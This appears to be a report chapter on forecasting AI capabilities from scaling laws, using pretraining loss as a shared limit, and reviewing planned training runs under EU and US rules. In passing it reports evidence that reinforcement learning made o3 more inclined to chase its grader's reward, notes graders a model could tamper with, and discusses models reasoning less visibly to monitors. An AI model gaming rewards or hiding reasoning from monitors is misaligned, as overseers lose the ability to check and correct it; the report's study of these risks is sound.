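If every small model scores at chance, there is no trend to extend. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a partial way round this. They took checkpoints of a small model, fine-tuned each on examples of the task and tested it. The fine-tuned checkpoints began to beat chance at a higher loss than untouched ones, so the ability appeared earlier in training, and more examples brought it forward further. The researchers described the shift with the formula

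E(D) = k·(log D)^α + c

where D is the number of examples, E is the loss at which scores start to rise, and k, α and c are fitted constants. They then extended the curve back to the few examples that fit in a prompt, which gives the loss at which a model without fine-tuning should show the ability.

Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to a model with 3 billion weights and checked it on models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tests they used, the predicted loss was within 0.1 nats of the true one. This is a wide margin, since moving the S-curve in the invented example by 0.1 would turn a score of 50% into 27% or 73%. They could predict when an ability would appear using models trained with as little as 1/4.3 of the computation needed for exam questions, 1/3.9 for mathematical word problems, and only about half for the other two tests. A company planning a run ten times as large as its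 last one would be well outside that range. They also forecast that LLaMA 2 models would begin to solve a set of hard programming problems at about 325 billion weights. The largest model in that family had 70 billion weights and solved 0.16% of the problems. Meta released no LLaMA 2 model of the forecast size, so the forecast can't be checked.

A newer method gives small models part of the answer. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, tried three kinds of hint. They showed the model the beginning of a worked solution, showed it the whole solution with some words hidden, or let a stronger model that had seen the solution influence each word of the answer. With enough help, even very weak models got some questions right, and their scores rose smoothly with both the size of the hint and the computation used in training. Leaving out adjustments for the lowest and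 highest possible scores, the fitted law is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·log C + b·H + d)))

where H is the size of the hint and a, b and d are constants. The researchers fit the law to small models at every hint level, then set H to zero and C to the computation of the large model.

The results are the best so far for tests on which small models fail. On mathematical word problems, the version with a stronger model as helper used models trained with at most 10^20 arithmetic operations to forecast the score of a model trained with a thousand times as many. The true score was 25.9%, and the forecast was within 3 percentage points of it. An ordinary curve fitted to the same small models' scores gave a forecast 13 points too low. Across several model families and three tests, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without. In one family, an ordinary curve through the scores of two small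 models predicted almost 100% for a larger one that scored 12%.

When van Adrichem and colleagues used mostly one training run at each model size instead of several, the average forecast error for the version with a helper rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. They also left out cases in which every model in a family scored zero without hints, since a correct forecast there would be trivial. A safety reviewer would want those cases included, because they would show how often the method predicts an ability that does not appear.

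### The record on exam questions and short tasks

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known early forecast. Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI registered a prediction of its results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The forecast succeeded across a roughly thousandfold gap in computation between the smaller models and GPT-4, but the conditions were favourable. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups according to how smaller models had done on them. It also forecast the average logarithm of the success rate, which works only if the small models sometimes succeed. Even so, GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

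This kind of extrapolation failed on other tasks. In one called Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, so extrapolation would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because a forecaster has to predict how the probabilities of the wrong answers will change, as well as that of the right one. A larger model might raise the probability of the right answer from 10% to 20% but raise that of one wrong answer from 8% to 25%, so that it now gets the question wrong. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in five model families in *Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale*. On a science test, the logarithm of the right answer's probability was strongly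 correlated with training computation for about 90% of questions. That share fell to about 40% when they compared the right answer only with the other options, and marking each answer right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, gathered existing data and found that scores followed a linear scaling law closely in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. Some of the other 61% may still be predictable, because they may follow a smooth curve of another shape. But a forecaster has to know the shape in advance, and several shapes may fit the results from a few small models equally well. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of the field, gives a more optimistic assessment of the link that Du and colleagues found between loss and ability, which seems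 to hold across changes in architecture as well as size, as long as the training data stay the same.

Krajewski and colleagues disputed the pessimists' view using 130 training runs of models with up to 17 billion weights, scored on twelve tests. They fitted their direct formula to the smaller runs and used it to predict scores for runs with up to 6.7 times as much computation. The average error was about 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6, on mathematical word problems. In a comparison of methods, the average relative error was 2.0% for the direct formula and more than 6% for both versions of the two-stage method. The two-stage curves often fitted the small runs better but predicted the larger runs less accurately, because errors in the predicted loss carried over into the predicted score.

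This reply is convincing for ordinary tests under controlled conditions. But Krajewski and colleagues excluded runs that scored less than five percentage points above chance. In the invented example, that rule would discard the smallest run and barely keep the next, leaving one point, which is too few to fit a curve. The results also depended on the training data. When they trained models on general web text alone, scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance.

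In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) replaced fixed formulas with a small neural network trained on the histories of other training runs. The network uses the test scores so far and the probabilities a model assigns to individual tokens, which an average loss would hide. On 66 tasks its mean error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves, even though the researchers gave those curves the true future loss. Its error ranges were also sensible, with 77.6% of the results falling inside ranges meant to contain 80%.

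However, the network needs data from the first 20% of a run to make its predictions, so the method is better suited to supervising a run than to approving one before it starts. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a model predicts each step of an expert's solution. One use of these measures has the same limitation because it relies on early checkpoints. It forecasts scores across an eighteenfold increase in computation with about half the error of existing methods.

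### Forecasts of agents that have come due

Some forecasts of what AI agents would be able to do are now old enough to check. In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, predicted scores for January 2026 on three tests:

- SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix real problems in published software.
- Cybench, which consists of 40 professional-level tasks from hacking competitions, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*.
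- RE-Bench, which covers machine-learning research and gives human experts a score of 1.

Companies no longer published how much computation they used, so Pimpale and colleagues started from release dates. They fitted a line from release date to Elo rating, a score based on people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers, and then an S-curve from Elo rating to test score. In backtests on 38 models, the method's typical error was about 9.5 percentage points on ordinary tests, though some backtests looked only two months ahead. Pimpale and colleagues made separate forecasts for a simple harness and for the best published ones because the harness made a large difference to scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the software problems with the simple harness and 62% with the best.

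A public survey of 413 forecasters asked about the same three tests at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the median answers and the results for software and research. The Cybench result below comes from Anthropic's own tests.

| Test | Trend forecast, simple harness | Trend forecast, best harness | Survey median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
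| Cybench | 55% | 66% | Too low | 89%, on 35 of the 40 tasks |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | – | 1.1 | 1.13 |

Both approaches overestimated progress in software. So did AI 2027, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, which predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. The best score at that time was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. On research tasks, the survey forecast was almost exactly right, but the forecast from the trend was far too low.

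The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* confirms that scores on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, rose faster than the survey's combined forecast. They also rose faster than Pimpale and colleagues predicted. They expected agents with the best harness to reach 90% in December 2026, with a 95% interval that began in April 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, reached 89% on the tasks the company could run. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved all of those tasks on every attempt.

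The five missing tasks leave some doubt about how far off the forecast was. If Opus 4.5 had failed all five, it would have scored about 78%, still well above the forecast of 66%. If Opus 4.6 had failed them all, it would have scored 87.5%, just short of the 90% mark. But Opus 4.6 never failed on the other 35 tasks, so it would be surprising if it failed all five of these. A model therefore probably did reach 90% before the interval began.

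Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low. Nearly all their data came from models that had improved mainly through pretraining, and the shift to reasoning models was only beginning. They also suspected that few people had worked hard to get good Cybench scores out of existing models. Both are likely reasons the forecasts were too low, and both could recur, because a trend fitted to past scores reflects only the training and elicitation methods that produced them.

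Three tests are a small sample, and these forecasts are for the best model in the field at a given date. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 was for a particular training run, but it covered a harmless skill. A reviewer deciding whether a training run should go ahead needs a forecast of a dangerous skill for that particular run.

### Why dangerous abilities are harder to forecast

Small models provide very few successes to learn from, because most cannot complete any part of a serious attack on a computer network. The tests are also expensive. van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt by a leading model on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network costs roughly $3,000 to $5,000, so a hundred attempts would cost at least $300,000. A small model would be cheaper to run but might fail every time.

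Hints could help here. A tester could replay the first part of a successful attack and let the model continue. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest this for agents in general but have not tried it. Somebody must already have carried out the attack, which is possible for a practice network but not for a kind of attack that nobody has thought of. For biological weapons, the worked solutions would themselves be dangerous. Fine-tuning raises a similar problem, since the developer would have to collect examples of the harmful task and train a model on them. Snell and colleagues also doubt that fine-tuning would work as well for agents that must combine many skills.

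Most of the successful forecasts are of averages over many questions, where the errors on individual questions partly cancel out, but a capability threshold usually concerns one ability. Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's overall score on a collection of agent tasks. The same score could come from a model that was good at using shopping websites and poor at operating a computer, or the reverse, so a reviewer worried about one of these tasks would learn little from it.

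Post-training adds uncertainty that small pretraining runs cannot remove. The formulas of Krajewski and colleagues describe models straight after pretraining. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what a reviewer needs. It uses about 7,000 published models to estimate, for each amount of pretraining computation, a score that only about 2% of post-trained models exceed. On four of six tests, the limit estimated from one period's models held to within two percentage points for the next period's models. On hard mathematics, the limit kept rising because developers learned to get more out of the same pretraining.

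Gains from post-training also varied by subject. Base models were already close to the limit on tests of knowledge but far below it in mathematics and in following instructions. Writing an exploit resembles mathematics more than recall, since it takes many steps of reasoning and a computer can check the result. If the comparison holds, forecasts based on pretraining will be least reliable for the cyber abilities that reviewers most want to predict.

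A forecast can still affect the decision on a run if the developer reports it as a range. In the invented example, a safety policy might require stronger protection for the weights of any model that scores 40% or more. The central forecast of 50% is above that threshold, but the range of 38% to 62% extends below it and accounts only for error in the loss. Because the protection has to be ready when the run starts, the developer should plan for a score of 62%. Even if the whole range were below 40%, the developer would have to ask whether a better harness or a new kind of post-training could raise the score past the threshold, as happened with Cybench.

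## Pretraining loss as a warning sign and as a limit

When post-training improves, the same loss comes with a higher test score, so a forecast that converts loss into a score will be too low. Pachocki has proposed setting limits on the loss itself. In the essay of 22 November 2026 that contained OpenAI's loss figures, Pachocki argued that developers should compare their models by log-perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. As Kaplan restates the proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would commit not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. "We must establish a stopping point," Pachocki told MIT Technology Review two weeks after the essay, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

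### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI has tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019. From GPT-3.5 onwards, it has measured perplexity on code from its own codebase, which it keeps out of the training data. A model trained on the test text could partly reproduce it, so its loss would reflect memorization more than skill. Private code is a sensible choice because it is unlikely to have been copied elsewhere online.

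overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures from the essay. The table adds four models whose losses Kaplan cited in reply.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 0.904 | 40% |
| o3 | 0.902 | 41% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| The model that began producing major mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
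| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

The last column is e raised to minus the loss, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens. These small differences multiply over a long text. When the loss falls from 0.91 to 0.76, a 100-token passage becomes about three million (e¹⁵) times as probable.

If a developer's scaling law predicts a loss of 0.70 for a planned training run, a reviewer with this table can say that the base model will be well past the level at which an earlier base model began to produce major mathematics, and that OpenAI's chief scientist expects something new near that loss. That is enough reason to have strong security and monitoring ready on the first day.

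The reviewer can't predict what the new abilities will be. OpenAI matched 0.76 with mathematics only after seeing the results, and Pachocki's range for the next abilities gives little information about what they are. A reviewer could not have used the table to predict the loss at which a model would learn to write browser exploits.

As a limit, loss has a practical advantage over a test of dangerous abilities, because developers measure it throughout pretraining and it usually falls gradually. A company that has agreed to stop at 0.70 can therefore tell when it is approaching that limit. A reading taken partway through is only approximate, because developers usually make smaller adjustments to the weights near the end of a run, which lowers the loss further.

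### The break in early 2026

OpenAI's series covers 13 models. In Cotra and Denain's fit, loss fell by 0.022 a year before February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast. METR later gave a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

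Even at the low end of that range, a forecast based on the earlier years would be far off. At the old rate, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 takes almost seven years. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of late 2025 was still close to GPT-4's level, yet the company reached 0.76 in 2026. The next step, from 0.76 to 0.70, would take two years and nine months at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. A year after the break, the predictions from the two rates differ by 0.134. On the invented S-curve used earlier to illustrate forecasting, that difference raises an expected test score from 50% to 79%.

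This problem mostly affects forecasts that start from a date. A developer who trains small models with the new methods and fits a fresh scaling law may still predict the large run's loss quite well, because the improvement already shows in the small runs. Regulators and other outsiders usually have only the dates and results of published models, and they would not have foreseen the improvement by fitting a trend line to those. They therefore have reason to ask for small runs that use the planned run's methods.

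Whether the new rate will last depends on its cause. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment thread on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a fairly mundane explanation and criticizes METR for leaving it out. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research and used computing capacity it already had for a few larger runs in quick succession. If the company had spread the whole improvement evenly over the time since GPT-4's release in March 2023, loss would have fallen by about 0.04 a year.

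Anthropic's figures give this explanation some support. After Kaplan published the company's loss curve, METR reported that Anthropic's loss also seemed to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks the difference may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's had kept falling. A backlog at OpenAI would produce that pattern, but it would not explain why Anthropic sped up at all. Something common to both companies, such as AI agents helping with the research, may therefore have contributed too. The next few models should help to distinguish the explanations, because the fall in loss would slow again once a backlog ran out, whereas help from AI should continue or grow.

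Some of the break could also come from the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for GPT-4o's new way of splitting text into tokens. If the new method cut the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token would carry more of the total loss, and GPT-4o's 0.904 would equal only 0.86 on GPT-4's scale. The change came in 2024, so it can't have produced a break in 2026, but it could have hidden earlier progress and made the break look sharper than it was.

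### Loss and capability sped up at different times

If loss measured capability well, general indices of capability should also have started rising faster in early 2026. Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, nor METR's index shows that change.

Three METR researchers suggested a reason in a note of 5 December, which METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its research reports. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from writing more text before they answer. Benchmarks let models write at length, so scores can rise because models gain more from that writing, while the loss hardly changes. If OpenAI's progress came mostly from longer reasoning in some years and from better pretraining in others, an index could rise steadily throughout.

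The years before the break fit this explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread opened in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that the best ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and that OpenAI's models were responsible. OpenAI's loss barely changed in that period. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning caused both accelerations. According to overfeed.news, the essay that proposes perplexity as a measure also acknowledges that writing out a chain of reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity.

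A reviewer would therefore have needed the indices to notice the speed-up of 2024 and OpenAI's loss to notice the change in pretraining in 2026. METR's explanation is still a hypothesis. A developer could test it by giving base models with different losses the same post-training and comparing them with a fixed limit on text per answer.

### How much a cap would slow progress

A cap on loss would leave developers free to improve everything that comes after pretraining. Ivanov tried to measure how fast that alone moves capability, using 19 reasoning models with published weights. They came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranged from 8 billion to a trillion weights. Ivanov proceeded as follows:

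1. Measure the loss of each model's base version on text published after all the models' training data ended, and adjust it for differences in how the models split text into tokens.
2. Look up the ECI score of the finished model.
3. Fit a straight-line formula, score = a + b · loss + c · release date.
4. Read off c, the number of points gained per year when the loss stays the same.
5. Divide c by the yearly gain of the best open-weight reasoning models.

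The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year, so the ratio is

6.9 / 13.3 ≈ 0.52

This is how Ivanov arrived at the 52% mentioned earlier. On these figures, the best open-weight models would gain about 14 points over two years under a cap, instead of 27. Ivanov concludes that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, but adds that this might still be worthwhile, or even the right amount of slowdown.

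The 52% is an upper bound because it describes a period in which developers were also free to work on pretraining. If pretraining were capped, they would move researchers and computers to post-training, and the remaining progress would probably speed up. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and o3, released in April 2025, have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on Anthropic's version of the ECI. That is about three times Ivanov's yearly figure, if the two versions of the index have similar scales. Much of the gain may have been a single jump from the invention of reasoning models. Ivanov's sample excludes that jump because all 19 models were already reasoning models.

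The split between what loss explains and what date explains is also less certain than the good fit suggests. If later models tend to have lower losses, the two explanations overlap and are hard to separate with only 19 models. Results changed more when Ivanov looked at models from only one company, though 52% stayed within the margin of error. One large model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, is missing because it did not fit on the machine. Open-weight developers can also train their models on the answers of stronger closed models, which might raise scores at a fixed loss in a way that the leading companies could not repeat. Ivanov is least sure that the result would hold for those companies once a cap is in force.

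Toby Ord had objected that OpenAI measures loss on code, and that recent models train more heavily on code. Ivanov repeated the analysis with web text, code and miscellaneous material, and the main result hardly changed, which is reassuring. Scores on individual collections of text agreed less well, which is a reason to use several.

### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan replied to Pachocki on 4 December, published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

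Most importantly, loss misses much of what makes models capable. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports a comparison that uses OpenAI's losses and Anthropic's version of the ECI.

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A pretraining loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. On a smaller scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan thinks loss tends to give a lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound. A low loss is therefore a good reason to expect a capable model, though a model with a high loss may still be capable.

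Loss can also mislead about the base model itself. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one, because perplexity also depends on confidence. For example, a model whose first choice of token is right 90% of the time might give the correct token a probability of 0.6 when it is right and 0.01 when it is wrong, for a loss of 0.92. Another model might be right only 80% of the time but give the correct token a probability of 0.55 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. Its loss would be only 0.66, even though it makes twice as many mistakes.

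Kaplan's next objection is that companies could game the number. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary in Japanese, Kaplan notes that the set-up of the training and the format of the test can both move it. Ivanov gives an extreme case, a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite as soon as a Z appears in the test, yet it could be arbitrarily capable. A milder version would be enough to get under a cap. Suppose that a model has a loss of 0.70, and its developer trains it to give a probability of one in a billion to a punctuation mark that makes up one in every hundred tokens of the test. Each of those tokens now costs 20.7 nats, and the average becomes

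0.99 × 0.70 + 0.01 × 20.7 ≈ 0.90

which is about the loss of GPT-4o. A little fine-tuning after the measurement would probably restore the punctuation.

An auditor who could see the probabilities token by token would notice this trick immediately. It would be harder to catch a company that left code in its house style out of the training data, for example, which would raise the model's loss on the company's codebase without making it much worse at programming. Kaplan suggests that scrutiny from regulators might deter such gaming. The Rupture Brief notes that under OpenAI's published proposal, each company would measure itself on its own private code and no outsider would verify the figures.

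The remaining objection is that a cap on pretraining alone would give companies reason to pretrain smaller models and put them through heavier reinforcement learning, and "that may be a more dangerous path". The concern is reasonable, given the evidence from o3 that more reinforcement learning can make a model more inclined to do what its grader rewards. But that evidence comes from one training run, and nobody has compared two equally capable models, one with more pretraining and the other with more reinforcement learning, to see which behaves worse. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence of a drawback to better pretraining, which is that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning. That leaves less for human or automated monitors to read. A cap on loss would limit this problem but encourage the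 shift to reinforcement learning that Kaplan describes.

### The case for an imperfect shared measure

Supporters of the proposal mostly accept that loss is an incomplete measure. Cotra, whom Don't Worry About the Vase quotes, called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around" in many schemes for pacing AI development. The blog says that loss misses at least half the picture, but still wants every leading company to publish its figures. It doesn't think the figures need to be comparable between companies at first, because the change from one model to the next within a company is already informative. METR could see the break in OpenAI's series even though the series had its own scale, and could compare its shape with that of Anthropic's.

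Loss also reflects improvements in method, which a count of raw computation does not. Faisal reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Outsiders had assumed far more, so people who judged those models by estimated computation underestimated how efficiently they were trained.

Agreement on a common measure would also matter for competition. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". A company is more likely to stop at a limit if it can see that its rivals are stopping at a similar one. Companies can't see this at present, because a loss of 0.70 on OpenAI's code isn't comparable to a loss of 0.70 on Anthropic's.

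That could be fixed without much new research. An outside body could keep a collection of recent text that no developer has trained on, replace it regularly and report each model's loss per byte. Ivanov did something similar for open-weight models with a small research group's resources. For closed models, the body would need access to the base versions, perhaps through the auditors whom Kaplan wants to place inside companies. Using several kinds of text would make the test harder to game, because a weakness trained into a model for one kind would stand out against its results on the others.

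Instead of a single cap, Kaplan proposes a set of measures: a capability index taken after post-training, direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Pachocki's proposal also allows for measurements besides loss, so the two companies are closer than the headlines about their dispute make them seem. Kaplan's measures are better evidence of danger, but a developer can't test whether a model evades monitoring or score it after post-training until the model exists. Before a training run, a reviewer has only the scores of earlier models and a forecast, and loss is the quantity developers forecast best.

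The forecast is therefore more useful for restricting a planned run than for approving it. If the expected loss is below an agreed limit, a capable model is likely, so the reviewer has good grounds to require stronger safeguards or refuse the run. If the expected loss is above the limit, the reviewer learns much less, since o3 and GPT-4o would both have passed. Approval would also have to depend on the developer's plans for reinforcement learning, including how much computation it intends to use and when it will pause to test the model.

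## Reviewing a planned training run

A forecast affects a training run only if someone with authority over the run acts on it. In a planned-run review, that person considers the forecast and makes a decision before the run starts. Companies and laws currently provide only parts of such a review, and a bill before the US Congress would go further.

### What the developer submits

Suppose a company wants to pretrain a model with ten times the computation of its last one. A reviewer would need four things from it:

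- **The training plan.** Besides the data, architecture and amount of computation, it should cover the reinforcement-learning tasks and their graders. It should also list the changes that would reopen the review, such as a new set of tasks.
- **A forecast with an error range.** The company forecasts each ability for which it has a capability threshold, using small runs trained with the planned methods. It reports how far its past forecasts missed, and names the abilities it cannot forecast.
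- **A threat model.** This covers thieves, dishonest employees and malicious users, as well as the AI model itself.
- **Evidence of safeguards that work on the first day.** A promise to protect the weights is not enough. The reviewer needs the results of simulated attacks on the checkpoint store, and the name of the person who can stop the run at night.

The reviewer first looks for flaws that are visible in the written plan, such as a grader that the model could tamper with. The reviewer then compares the top of each forecast range with the matching threshold. If the range reaches the threshold, the reviewer asks whether the safeguard for it already works and, if not, when it will.

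Suppose a model is forecast to score between 5% and 30% on a test of writing exploits, and the company's policy requires stronger protection for the weights at 20%. If that protection is already running and the rest of the plan is sound, the run can proceed. If the protection is running but the company has no safeguard yet against misuse by its own staff, the reviewer might let the run start on conditions, such as stopping at agreed points for tests, keeping the model away from staff until then, and seeking separate approval for reinforcement learning. If engineers need two more months to finish protecting the weights, the reviewer should delay the run. The reviewer should refuse only when more time would not help, because nobody knows how to build the safeguard or because the plan itself contains something unacceptable, such as rewards for attacks on real hospitals. The company can then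 submit a different plan.

### Who decides

In practice, the company's executives decide. They know the plan best, but a delay would hurt them, while much of the harm from an accident would fall on other people. Representative Greg Casar, a sponsor of the bill in Congress, argues that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

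Outside evaluators can reduce the problem but not remove it. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given METR researchers access similar to an employee's. Someone with that access can check whether the documents match what engineers are doing, but cannot stop the run.

A government agency could have that power, though Lorica expects agencies to struggle to hire enough people who understand these systems. Private testing firms could also have it, but Lorica points out that before the financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many shaky mortgage securities got top grades. Lorica would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products against independent standards. Manufacturers pay for those tests too, so this model depends on having clear standards. Nobody has a standard for AI training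 plans as clear as, for example, a temperature that a cable's insulation must withstand without melting.

### Laws in force, repealed and proposed

The European Union's AI Act, which is in force, can require a company to report a training run before it is finished. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or of learning that it will. Companies reserve computing capacity well ahead, so they can usually tell before the run begins. A company may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold as posing one.

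The company does not need the Commission's approval, however, and can start the run on the day it submits the notification. The Commission's powers to restrict or recall a model apply to the European market. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later. According to Forkast, a trade-news site, the Commission has requested information from more than 30 AI companies.

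Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following its voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories write a safety framework, in which they estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their existing models have reached. They may give the estimate as a range or a probability distribution, and they must justify it. This is close to the forecast a planned-run review needs, although it covers a company's future models in general. Signatories also promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Their detailed report on a model's risks, tests and safeguards is due around its release, long after the decision to train it.

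For a little over a year, the United States required companies to report planned training runs. Under President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, they had to report their training plans, how they protected the model weights, and the results of safety tests. The order covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the data were mainly biological sequences. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports that would include runs planned for the next six months. It never finalized the rule, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

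California's Senate Bill 1047 came closer to a review before training. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. Before training began, the developer would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model against theft and be able to shut it down completely. The developer would not have needed official approval for the run, but starting without these measures would have been illegal. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

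A year later Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, which has been in force since January 2026. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward it. All developers of such models must publish a report by the time they release one, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a general framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law does not require a check before a particular training run. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify their claims. The approach is meant to produce evidence for later laws, and it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The most useful evidence for reviewing a planned run would be a comparison of what companies expected before training with what they found afterwards,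 but the law does not require them to publish one.

### A bill that would require permission

In September 2026 Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, also called the Ban Superintelligence Act. It would permanently prohibit AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, and it would create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that work on "advanced" systems would stop immediately and could resume once the department had its staff and rules. The sponsors' summary defines advanced systems as those trained with 10²⁵ operations or more.

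Any company that builds or sells advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. Roll Call reports that the department's rules would also require companies to submit plans before development and obtain final approval before public deployment. On these accounts, the charter covers the company rather than each run, but the department would be unusually well equipped to check a plan. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports that it would have complete access to the companies' data centres and other infrastructure and could adjust the threshold as technology advances. The penalties include up to 20 years in prison and, for companies, what Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, call the "corporate death penalty".

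The bill also lists abilities that would count as precursors of superintelligence, including helping to design weapons, deceiving humans and modifying the system's own functions. The department could check a plan against the figure of 10²⁵, but the plan would not show whether the model will have these abilities. To judge that, the department would have to rely on forecasts or wait for a model to test.

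Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats won a majority in November, but Wilkins thinks it is unclear whether their moderates will support the bill, and Trump has resisted calls for more oversight. If the present Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

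| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Operations | Duty before training ends | Can officials stop the run in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | 10²⁵ | Notify the Commission | No |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked January 2025 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biological data | Report plans and security | No |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | 10²⁶, and a cost above $100 million | Have a protocol, security and a shutdown ready | No approval step |
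| California SB 53 | In force | 10²⁶ | Publish a general framework (large companies) | No |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Proposed | 10²⁵, adjustable | Hold a charter and submit a plan | Yes, by withholding the charter |

### Why laws count operations

Every rule in the table uses the amount of computation, because it follows from the plan by simple arithmetic. For an ordinary language model, pretraining takes about

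operations ≈ 6 · N · D

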